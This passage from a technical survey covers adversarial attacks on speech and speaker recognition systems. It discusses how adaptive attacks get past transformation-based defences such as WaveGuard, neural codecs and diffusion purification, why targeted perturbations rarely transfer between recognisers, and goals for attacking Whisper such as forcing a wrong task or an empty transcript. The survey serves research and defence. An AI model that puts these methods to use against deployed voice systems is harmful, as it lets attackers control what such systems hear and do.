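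Mel inversion disturbs DeepSpeech even though DeepSpeech computes its own features from mel energies. This happens because the rebuilt sound's mel spectrogram differs slightly from the original's. The defence therefore relies on both reconstruction errors and the information the mel spectrogram discards.

Detecting an attack is easier than undoing it. In one example of the masked attack, four of the five transformations restored the original sentence, "this is no place for you". In an example of the room-robust attack, none did, but the transcripts still differed from the attacker's phrase.

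The detector can also miss attacks that change only a few characters of the transcript. These tests couldn't show this because their target phrases had nothing to do with the recordings. For mel inversion on DeepSpeech, the threshold t is 0.33. Turning "do not open the door" into "do now open the door" changes only one character in 20, so even if the conversion removes the perturbation completely, the CER is 0.05 and the detector raises no alarm.

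### Attacking through the transformation

An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation, which makes the attack adaptive. To get past WaveGuard, both versions of the recording must produce the target phrase p:

minimise CTC(x + δ, p) + CTC(g(x + δ), p), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The second term requires a gradient through g. The attacker can backpropagate through differentiable steps, such as those in Griffin–Lim mel inversion, and use a substitute gradient for rounding steps, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3. If g is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

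The WaveGuard researchers used the straight-through gradient for quantisation and filtering, and wrote differentiable versions of the other three transformations. Like Carlini and Wagner, they lowered the limit on δ after each success. The next table gives the average peak of the perturbation in 16-bit units and its level relative to the speech. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial recording shows a larger difference between its transcripts than a randomly chosen clean one does, so a detector with an AUC of 0.5 or less is no better than guessing.

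| Transformation | Starting limit | Peak of δ | Level | Target phrase after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
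| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

Filtering gave almost no protection. Mel inversion failed only when the perturbation's peak was 30 times the peak needed without a defence, or about 18% of the speech's peak, which listeners would clearly hear. The mel detector was still right 98.5% of the time against perturbations computed without the defence and scaled up to a peak of 8,000.

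These figures show how much distortion this particular attack needed, and a better one might need less. The LPC detector caught every attack that used the straight-through gradient, even when the perturbation's peak was higher than the speech's, but a proper gradient broke the same defence at −16.7 dB. The search through mel inversion also seems to have worked poorly, since at the limit of 500 it produced the target phrase on the untransformed recording in only 34% of cases, although a peak of 81 is enough when there is no defence. In the defence's favour, the attacker knew the random noise that the LPC step would use, and a defender could draw new noise each time. The researchers tested only targeted adaptive attacks, so it isn't clear how much distortion an attacker would need to cause a wrong transcript without choosing its words.

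### Does every time step have to survive?

Adaptive attacks have broken most defences of this kind for images. *WaveGuard* argues that speech recognition is different because a targeted attack has to control the transcript at every time step, for both the input audio x and its transformed version g(x), while an attack on an image classifier only has to produce one label for both versions of the image.

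The results in the table don't fit this explanation well. The recogniser and the target phrases were the same in every row, so the attacker always had to get the same number of symbols right. Yet filtering raised the necessary peak only from 81 to 92, while mel inversion raised it to 2,461. The effect of the transformation on the waveform evidently matters much more than the number of time steps.

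An older detector is further evidence against the argument. It compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. To fool it, an attacker also needs the right symbols at many time steps in both the shortened and the full recording. But *WaveGuard* reports that an adaptive attack beat this detector every time with very little extra perturbation. Cutting a recording short leaves the remaining samples unchanged, whereas mel inversion changes nearly all of them.

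The number of time steps may still add to the difficulty. A fair test would attack a recogniser and a single-label classifier in the same way, with the same transformation in front of each. Another would compare target phrases of different lengths. WaveGuard's phrases ranged from "hey google" to "hey google cancel my medical appointment", but the published results average over all of them.

### Transformations for speaker recognition

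By WaveGuard's argument, these defences should be easier to break in speaker recognition, because it outputs a single label. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 transformations on a system that uses MFCCs to identify which of ten people is speaking. Four of the transformations change the samples in the time domain by rounding, adding noise or smoothing. Three remove frequencies, and seven apply ordinary speech or music compression.

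The other eight are versions of a new method, feature compression, which acts after the front end. It treats the features of each frame as a point in space, groups similar points with k-means, and replaces each group with its average. In the best version, this leaves one feature vector for every five frames. K-means starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies from run to run. It also ignores the order of the frames, which is acceptable for recognising a voice but not for transcribing speech.

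The table shows the accuracy of selected defences against attacks designed without taking them into account. The maximum-norm attack takes 100 gradient steps and changes each sample by at most 0.002 of full scale, or about 65 units. The Euclidean attacks minimise the energy of δ instead. The weak one stops as soon as it succeeds, while the strong one continues until the wrong answer's score is ahead by a wide margin.

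| Defence | Clean | Maximum norm | Euclidean, weak | Euclidean, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| Rounding of samples | 86.8% | 67.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 84.6% | 0% |
| Opus compression | 88.6% | 23.3% | 84.0% | 31.5% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
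| Feature compression of MFCCs | 94.0% | 20.8% | 91.4% | 42.0% |

Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that time-domain transformations often work best against maximum-norm attacks, and feature-level ones against Euclidean attacks. The first conclusion makes sense because rounding in steps of 512 units is much larger than the attack's changes of 65. The second holds only for the weaker Euclidean attacks, since added noise did much better than feature compression against the strong one. The weak attack produces audio that lies just over the decision boundary, with an SNR of 53 dB, so almost any change to the sound undoes it.

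Adaptive attacks using the straight-through gradient got past rounding and variable-bit-rate compression but mostly failed against constant-bit-rate compression. The researchers attribute the failure to the gradient, which assumes that the defence leaves the waveform nearly unchanged. That holds for variable-bit-rate compression, but constant-bit-rate compression alters the waveform more. The researchers expect better approximations to make the attacks more effective. Even with the straight-through gradient, many recordings got past constant-bit-rate MP3 when the perturbation could grow, which lowered the SNR from 53 dB to about 35 dB. This 18 dB drop is close to the extra 15 dB of distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed for MP3.

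Attacks that average over random draws also weakened the defences that add noise or compress features. Black-box attacks, which have to estimate a direction from the system's outputs, coped much less well with the randomness. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of voice cloning, calls the simpler methods of filtering, compression and smoothing easy to use but not effective.

Feature compression did better when Chen, Zhao and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. They used a different network, which recognises 251 speakers. Under an adaptive 100-step attack, its accuracy was 53.8% with adversarial training alone and 85.5% with feature compression added. Adding smoothing or downsampling instead lowered accuracy.

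But the researchers then tuned the attack by averaging over 275 random draws instead of 50 and taking smaller steps. Accuracy on a sample of 1,000 recordings fell to 60.6%, against 47.0% for adversarial training alone. Feature compression still added about 14 points, less than half the gain in the first test, and the attacker had to compute 27,500 gradients instead of 100. Single-label systems can thus also benefit from such defences, although with no fixed limit on distortion, an attack succeeded almost every time at an SNR of 15.6 dB.

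### Neural codecs and misleading gradients

A neural codec seems like a natural defence because it has learned to preserve the important features of speech. Most of these codecs encode sound in stages, each with its own codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors. The first stage selects the entry nearest to the encoder's output, and each later stage selects the entry nearest to the remaining error. Using more codebooks reproduces the sound, and potentially the perturbation, more faithfully.

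Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed audio through EnCodec, DAC or Mimi, with 2 to 32 codebooks, before giving it to Whisper or wav2vec 2.0. The attacks were untargeted and limited the maximum norm of the perturbation. On clean speech without a codec, the word error rate was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0.

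The table compares an attack that ignores the codec with an adaptive one that uses the straight-through gradient and averages over a little random noise. The adaptive attack was allowed to change the samples five times as much. The neural codecs and Opus use about 4.5 kilobits per second, and MP3 uses 8.

| Defence | Whisper, ignored | wav2vec 2.0, ignored | Whisper, adaptive | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive |
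|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs appear to protect both recognisers well, but on Whisper there is a sign that the search for an attack failed. An attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the perturbation limit did less damage than one who did not know about it. Because the codec picks the nearest codebook entry, its output changes in jumps, and the straight-through gradient contains no information about which change to the input would cause a jump.

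Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average during the attack. For an encoder output r and codebook entries eⱼ, the weights are

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ)

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the nearest entry. Suppose the entries are the numbers 0 and 1, and r is 0.40. The real codec chooses 0, and still does if the attacker moves r to 0.45. With τ = 0.1, the weighted average rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the attacker can tell that r is nearing the point where the choice flips. The attack lowers τ from 1 to 0.1 as it proceeds, and the researchers test the result on the real codec.

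This attack produced much higher word error rates at small and medium numbers of codebooks. Against the attack that ignored the codec, a medium number had often worked best, because few codebooks damaged the speech and many let the perturbation through. That advantage largely disappeared against the new attack, and using more codebooks often helped or made little difference. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune τ for each codec, so an attacker could probably do more damage.

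Attackers can also make the perturbation in the codec's latent space, as in the codec attack on classifiers described earlier. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that a lossy codec preserves these perturbations but discards those made to the waveform, and argues that compression is "better understood as an attack surface".

### Noise or reconstruction?

When a codec or another generative model removes an adversarial perturbation, disturbing the audio may contribute more to the defence than reconstructing it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares codecs with plain random noise and with AudioPure, which adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into sound step by step. AudioPure was originally tested on single-word commands,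 and a later method, WavePurifier, extends the idea to longer speech, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

The table shows equal error rates for one speaker verification system under a 50-step attack.

| Purifier | Clean | Attack ignores purifier | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| DAC codec | 1.70% | 18.85% | not tested |
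| SpeechTokenizer codec | 2.50% | 9.85% | not tested |
| AcademiCodec codec | 5.35% | 8.65% | not tested |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Random noise did better than all three codecs, and about as well as AudioPure, against the attack that ignored the purifier. When Bai and colleagues left out AudioPure's denoising network and kept only the noise, the error rate was 4.05%, so the noise accounted for nearly all of AudioPure's effect. This led them to train a network to select the noise, and the last row shows the result.

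Under the adaptive attack, the error rate is 41.6% with added noise and 10.4% with AudioPure. The denoising network hardly helped against the ordinary attack, so part of its apparent benefit against the adaptive one may come from making the gradient harder to follow, as with the codecs. Bai and colleagues also don't mention averaging the gradient over the random noise, a method that worked against random transformations in speaker recognition. A stronger attack could therefore raise the error rates for all three defences.

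A codec that purifies poorly can still be a good detector. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, passed recordings through 15 codecs and measured how much the verification score changed. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of genuine recordings, DAC caught 97.9% of the attacks, while EnCodec at a very low bit rate caught only 31.8%. Using DAC to purify the same attacks lowered the error rate from 90.6% to 29.3%, which is still far too high for use. Detection can work even when purification fails because it needs only a noticeable change in the score, not a return to the right answer. The researchers ran no adaptive attack.

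### Accuracy on clean audio

Defences that disturb the sound more tend to reduce accuracy more. In the speaker recognition study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, rounding, added noise, median smoothing and Opus each lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Variable-bit-rate AAC did not lower accuracy, but it gave no protection against the strong attacks. Feature compression is a partial exception. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when applied to features that include differences over time, although that version resisted strong attacks less well than the one in the table. In the codec study by Chen, Du and colleagues, passing clean speech through DAC raised the error rate only from 2.88% to 3.32%. For speech recognition, Opus and MP3 at low bit rates degraded wav2vec 2.0's performance more than the weak attack they were meant to stop.

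A detector doesn't change the transcript of clean audio, so its drawbacks are false alarms and added computing time. Mel inversion took 0.57 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech. The system also has to transcribe every recording twice.

Retraining the model on transformed audio can reduce the loss of accuracy. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, trained a small recogniser of spoken digits on speech without frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. Its word error rate on clean speech was 0.80%, against 0.79% for the original. Under attack, the word error rate measured against the attacker's phrase rose from 10% to 44%, where a high rate means that the attack failed. Adding a step that keeps only the slowest-changing component of the signal raised this rate to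 94%, but nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech, to 2.21%. Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks to later work. The filter alone would probably not stop one, because an attacker can compute the gradient through it and keep the perturbation below 7,000 Hz.

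## Why transcripts are harder targets than single labels

A keyword recogniser chooses from a short list of words, so a targeted attack only has to lift one score above the others. Trial and error is enough for this, as the genetic algorithm in *Did you hear that?* showed in 2018.

### Changing one word without a gradient

In this black-box attack, the algorithm keeps a set of altered copies of the recording and improves them over many rounds:

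1. Add random noise to some of the samples in every copy. The noise changes only the lowest 8 of a sample's 16 bits, so no sample moves by more than 255 units, or 0.8% of full scale.
2. Submit all the copies and read the score of the target word. Stop if the network's answer for the best copy is the target word.
3. Pick pairs of copies and mix the samples of each pair into a new copy. The probability of picking copy i is exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), where sᵢ is its score and the constant T sets how strongly the choice favours good copies.
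4. Occasionally add fresh noise to the new copies, then return to step 2.

The researchers attacked a small convolutional network that recognised 90% of one-second clips correctly. They took 50 clips of each of ten words, such as "yes" and "stop", and tried to turn every clip into each of the nine other words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts within 500 rounds, and the median time was 37 seconds. When any wrong word counted as a success, they always succeeded. In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word for 89%, the target word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. The researchers don't report how well people did on unaltered clips, so it isn't clear how many of the errors came from the noise.

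Olivier and Raj ran the same algorithm on seven full speech recognisers. They considered a whole sentence a much harder target, so they tried only to make the transcript wrong. Even so, 2,000 rounds at an SNR of about 20 dB raised the word error rate by just 7 to 20 percentage points. The recognisers were also larger than the keyword network and the recordings longer, so the form of the output isn't the only possible reason for the small effect.

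### Every frame has to come out right

A recogniser like DeepSpeech builds its transcript from one symbol per frame, at 50 frames a second. Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation on one recogniser and tries it on another, where each frame independently gives the desired symbol with probability 0.99. The probability that all n frames do so is 0.99ⁿ, which is 61% for one second of sound (50 frames) and 8% for five seconds (250 frames).

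This calculation is only an illustration, because neighbouring frames aren't independent and some frame errors don't change the transcript. The decoder merges repeated letters, so "ccaatt" still gives "cat" if the first "a" turns into a "c". The calculation also doesn't apply to a white-box attacker, who can keep adjusting the perturbation until every frame is right, as Carlini and Wagner did. The length of a transcript is mainly an obstacle for attackers who can't test their attack on the target model.

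A longer output makes a chosen phrase less likely but makes some error more likely, which is enough for an untargeted attack. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong frame is 39% over 50 frames and 92% over 250.

Olivier and Raj tested untargeted and targeted attacks on two recognisers that share an encoder, the part of the network that turns the input into an internal representation, but produce text from it in different ways. Untargeted perturbations computed on one recogniser, at an SNR of 25 dB, gave the other a word error rate of 121%. Targeted perturbations mostly failed, with a word error rate of 86% against the attacker's phrase. The two attacks also differ in method and strength, so the comparison isn't exact.

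### No transfer between identical recognisers

In their survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, varying only the random seed. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to target 11 phrases, such as "open the door". Some of the 17,243 adversarial recordings only just worked on the copy under attack, while others worked with high confidence. None produced its target phrase on another copy, or even placed it among that copy's ten most likely transcripts.

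Training with the same seed made no difference. Computations on graphics cards vary slightly from run to run, so even these copies ended up with different decision boundaries. The researchers also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of the iterated sign-gradient attack, with the perturbation limited to 5%. They kept only the recordings with a confidence above 0.9, about 240,000, and again none transferred.

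Some perturbations did transfer when the target was close to the original. If the correct transcript is "Mary had a little lamb", the recogniser's second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With the second choice as the target, 6.5% of the low-distortion recordings and 40% of the high-distortion ones transferred. With the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%. A stronger perturbation helped a great deal when the target was similar to the correct transcript, but not at all when it was an unrelated phrase.

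### Taking a small recogniser apart

In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the cause of limited transferability by changing one part of a recogniser at a time (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. It computes MFCCs, passes them through a recurrent layer, outputs a character for every frame and combines the characters into a word.

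The researchers trained five copies with the same data, settings and seed. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖² plus the loss for the target word. They turned each digit into every other digit and saved the result every 50 steps, up to 500. The copy under attack output the target with confidence above 0.99 for every saved recording. They tried these 4,050 recordings on the other four copies and counted a success when another copy also output the target. For each row of the table below, they made one change to the original design, trained five new copies and repeated the attack. Agreement is how often the copies give the same answer on clean input.

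| Version | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Images of digits instead of sound | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of recurrent layer | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of one character per frame | – | – | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 92% | 87% | 19% |
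| Four digits per recording instead of one | 95% | 86% | 4% |

Almost every perturbation transferred with the single-label version, even though it still had MFCCs and a recurrent layer. Neither component is therefore much of an obstacle by itself, and they seem to matter only when the network has to label each frame. A recurrent layer passes information from one frame to the next, so a small difference between two copies early in the recording may change the characters that follow.

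The measured transfer rate for four digits was 4%, close to the 0.42⁴ = 3% expected if each digit transfers independently 42% of the time. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

A larger vocabulary lowers the transfer rate for each word. Abdullah and colleagues attribute part of that drop to lower agreement between the copies, but they doubt that a five-point difference in agreement can explain a drop of more than 20 points. At 19% per word, a three-word phrase would transfer 0.7% of the time. In the DeepSpeech experiment, 5,875 recordings had three-word targets, so about 40 should have worked on any given copy. Since none did, DeepSpeech must be harder to fool on each word than the small recogniser, and the length of its phrases can't be the only reason the attacks failed.

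Replacing the MFCCs with learned layers raised transfer by 18 points, although each copy could now learn different filters. Abdullah and colleagues think that MFCCs smooth the features, which gives the network smoother decision boundaries. Their indirect evidence is that without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, as if the perturbation had become too specific to one copy. With MFCCs, the rate stayed constant. The 18-point rise fits the slightly lower transfer that Esmaeilpour and colleagues found between MFCC networks, but in both studies the two networks always took the same kind of input.

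The image test suggests that the recogniser's design, not the nature of sound, limits transfer. The researchers laid out each image of a handwritten digit as one long row of pixels and treated it as a recording. Only 19% of perturbations transferred, compared with 100% on an ordinary image classifier of about the same size, trained on a similar set of digits. This also weakens the survey's explanation that the randomness of graphics cards limits transfer. That randomness explains why two copies of a model differ, but image classifiers train on the same hardware and their perturbations still transfer.

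### From the small recogniser to real ones

Removing the recurrent layer raised transfer by 46 points in the small recogniser. To test whether the same change would help at a realistic scale, Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of wav2letter, which has no recurrent layer, on about 1,000 hours of speech, but no perturbation transferred between the copies.

The experiment with digits shows that each of these factors can reduce transfer, but not how much each contributes in a large system. If long outputs alone keep the transfer rate near zero, removing any other obstacle will have no visible effect. The researchers also changed only one factor at a time, so they couldn't measure how the factors combine. They set no limit on the perturbation and don't report its size, which may have differed between versions. The result for single labels is the most convincing, because the rate more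 than doubled while the rest of the network stayed the same.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real speech recognisers would remain robust to targeted transfer attacks because they need long outputs and large vocabularies. They also suggested protecting speaker recognition by having a speech recogniser check the spoken text first. However, an attacker who wants to pass for another speaker can say the required text. The perturbation then only has to change the apparent speaker, and the check stops it only if it also corrupts the transcript.

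### Weak perturbations or different models?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the survey's finding. They argued that the perturbations failed to transfer because they contained only weak features of the target phrase and fitted one DeepSpeech model too closely. In their view, robust perturbations matter more for transfer than similar models do.

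To test this, they attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same gradient method but added a noise model and a filter that kept frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They started from a two-second clip of a song and saved a recording every ten steps, which gave 150 recordings for each of ten phrases. For five phrases, some of the recordings also worked on other systems. The table gives the number that worked on each system.

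| Phrase | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

These results show that gradient attacks can transfer, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens. The recordings for a phrase are snapshots of a single optimisation, so the 141 successes aren't 141 independent tests. Chen and colleagues also counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the service's five. This lenient counting can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues had also searched the top ten and found nothing.

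The strength of the perturbation probably matters more. The SNRs were about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was between a quarter and two thirds of the song's. At that level, it can contain sounds that resemble the spoken phrase. This would explain why four of the five phrases worked more often on the commercial service than on the next version of DeepSpeech, since a good general recogniser should pick up speech-like sounds under music.

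Chen and colleagues' observations on timing also support this. The CTC loss accepts any alignment of the phrase with the frames, so an attack can make DeepSpeech output "weather" from a stretch of sound far too short for anyone to say the word. Such a stretch does not register as speech in another recogniser. The letter spacing was closer to that of synthetic speech in recordings made from one- and two-second clips than in those made from four-second clips, and the two-second clips gave the best results.

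In the near-miss experiment, high-distortion recordings transferred about six times as often as low-distortion ones, which also partly supports Chen and colleagues. But transfer depends on the models too, as results from another group of recognisers show.

### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT first learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of a recording, then learn to transcribe using labelled recordings. Olivier and Raj found the first signs that targeted perturbations transfer between such models. When they moved perturbations between two versions of wav2vec 2.0 that shared the first stage of training, the word error rate against the attacker's phrase was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. For perturbations computed on recognisers without self-supervised training, it was between 86% and 108%.

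Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, followed this up with a stronger attack on 85 recordings, each paired with a target sentence of similar length. They minimised the summed losses of two models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, for 10,000 steps, and used a third model to select the best perturbation. They also left dropout on during the attack. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, so a perturbation can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

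The next table shows results for ten of the twelve recognisers that were not used to create the attack. The average SNR was 30 dB. The targeted score is one minus the word error rate against the target, so a sentence with half its words right counts as 50%. The untargeted score is the word error rate against the true text, capped at 100%.

| Recogniser | Unlabelled training data | Targeted | Untargeted |
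|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two others | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC Large | none | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | none | 7.3% | 63.3% |
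| SpeechBrain Transformer | none | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | none | 5.9% | 86.4% |

The recognisers without self-supervised training got most of the true words wrong but almost never produced the target. Stronger noise, at 22 dB, raised the targeted score for most of the self-supervised models but lowered it for all four others. So stronger noise isn't always enough to produce the target, at least at these levels, which are still much quieter than those Chen and colleagues used.

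The models in the table differ in architecture as well as training, so Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch, without the self-supervised stage. They measured success as the percentage of the target's characters that came out right, on which two random sentences would score 15% to 20%. Perturbations transferred between versions that had the self-supervised stage and full training on transcripts scored 25% to 47%. The same perturbations scored only 7% to 11% on the versions trained from scratch. Perturbations computed on one from-scratch version scored 19% to 23% on the other.

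Lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The from-scratch versions were less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11%, but a self-supervised version with a word error rate of 11% was still vulnerable. Raw-waveform input can't explain it either, because the from-scratch versions also take raw samples. These simpler attacks used one source model and 1,000 steps, and in many cases they got some characters right but no whole words.

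The attack also needed dropout, without which it succeeded faster on its own model but no longer transferred. Chen and colleagues were right, then, that a perturbation can fit one model too closely. But dropout didn't help on recognisers without self-supervised training, so the models also had to be similar. Attacking several models at once doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* optimised perturbations on two versions of Demucs and tried them on a third, whose output sounded worse but remained intelligible.

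### Shared features and precise targets

Olivier and colleagues attribute these results to how precise the target is. There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, compared with ten possible answers for a small image classifier. They argue that a more precise target forces the attack to use more of the features a network has learned. The perturbation then transfers only if the second network has learned most of the same features.

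Two experiments support the first part of this argument. In the first, the researchers attacked an image classifier with ten classes and specified its top k choices in order. With k = 1, the attack transferred to another network over 30% of the time. As k increased, the transfer rate fell to about 10%, the level of chance, although the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the original network. In the second, the researchers trained five small speech recognisers that differed only in their random seed, and tried to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript. This worked on the other recognisers 18% of the time on average.

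The researchers compare the 18% with the 0% for whole phrases on DeepSpeech, which is a different network. Whole-sentence attacks on the same five recognisers would have made a cleaner comparison.

The second part of the argument is harder to test. Speech is redundant, so two recognisers can reach the same accuracy with different features. A self-supervised model has to predict the sound itself, which should force it to learn nearly all the useful features, so two such models should share more of them. Olivier and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but didn't measure the overlap. The lower scores on models trained on other speech collections suggest that shared training data also contributes. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a 2023 abstract of this work, calls self-supervised learning "a major cause" of the transfer, whereas the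 earlier paper called it the main cause.

The structure of the output can even help the attacker. Many recognisers use a language model to choose between similar transcripts, and adding one raised the targeted scores by 8 to 17 points. The target sentences were ordinary English, so the language model corrected transcripts that nearly matched them.

### Work since 2025

Recent studies have mostly measured untargeted transfer. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, started from three targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. They added a loss that pulls the altered recording towards a spoken version of the target phrase, xₜ:

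L = 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(xₜ))

E is the output of one layer of WavLM or a similar model, and cos is cosine similarity. With the extra loss, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper, and from 12.5% to 38.5% and from 26% to 62% on two commercial services. The SNR hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from louder perturbations. Early layers worked better than late ones, which fits the idea that transfer depends on features that recognisers share.

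However, Jin and colleagues counted an attack on these systems as a success if it changed more than half the transcript's characters, even if the result had nothing to do with the target phrase. The study therefore shows that the recordings cause more errors, not that the attacker can choose the words. The signal-to-noise ratio was also only about 9 dB, and a program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the recordings 1.7 out of 5.

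Liao and colleagues showed with waveform attacks that even untargeted attacks don't always transfer. Nafez and colleagues found strong transfer between public recognisers and their further-trained versions. This fits a suggestion in Abdullah and colleagues' survey that such pairs might be an exception, because further training may barely move the decision boundaries.

Nafez and colleagues argue that long outputs also make recognisers harder to defend. Whisper chooses each piece of its transcript from more than 50,000 tokens. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on the model being trained, has to make all these choices robust at once. It lowered the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, compared with 27.8% for their method, which relies partly on perturbations computed on the public model.

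They didn't run the same comparison on a single-label task, so the length of the output may not be the reason. A simpler explanation is that their method trains on the kind of perturbation used in the test. They also tested an attacker who knows the defence, trains a stand-in model in the same way and attacks that. Under this attack, the word error rate for Whisper-medium in Polish rose from 24.2% to 44.1%. For a version trained only on perturbations from the public model, it rose from 22.4% to 57.6%.

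## Current speech recognisers and audio language models as targets

DeepSpeech labels every frame of sound, so an attacker who wants it to output a particular sentence has to control all the frames. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, and a few special tokens control the process. This gives attackers some new goals, such as making the recogniser stop before it writes the first word.

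### From spectrogram to special tokens

Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second chunks and converts each one to a log mel spectrogram. An encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder reads these vectors as it writes the text. If y₀ stands for the special tokens that open every transcript, the probability of the tokens y₁ to y_M for a recording x is

P(y₁, …, y_M | x) = Πₘ P(yₘ | y₀, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

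In the multilingual versions of Whisper, the opening tokens mark the start, name the language and set the task, either transcription or translation into English. The user chooses the task, and Whisper detects the language if nobody specifies it. The decoder then adds tokens until it produces an end-of-text token. An attacker who controls only the sound can't edit the opening tokens, but can still try to influence each step.

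| Attacker's goal | What the sound has to change |
|---|---|
| Any errors | some of the text tokens |
| A chosen sentence | every text token, and the point where the text ends |
| The wrong language | one choice by the language detector |
| An empty transcript | the first token after the opening ones |
| A different task | the decoder's response to the task token |

Whisper comes in five sizes, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1.55 billion). The multilingual versions were trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech.

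### Errors and chosen sentences

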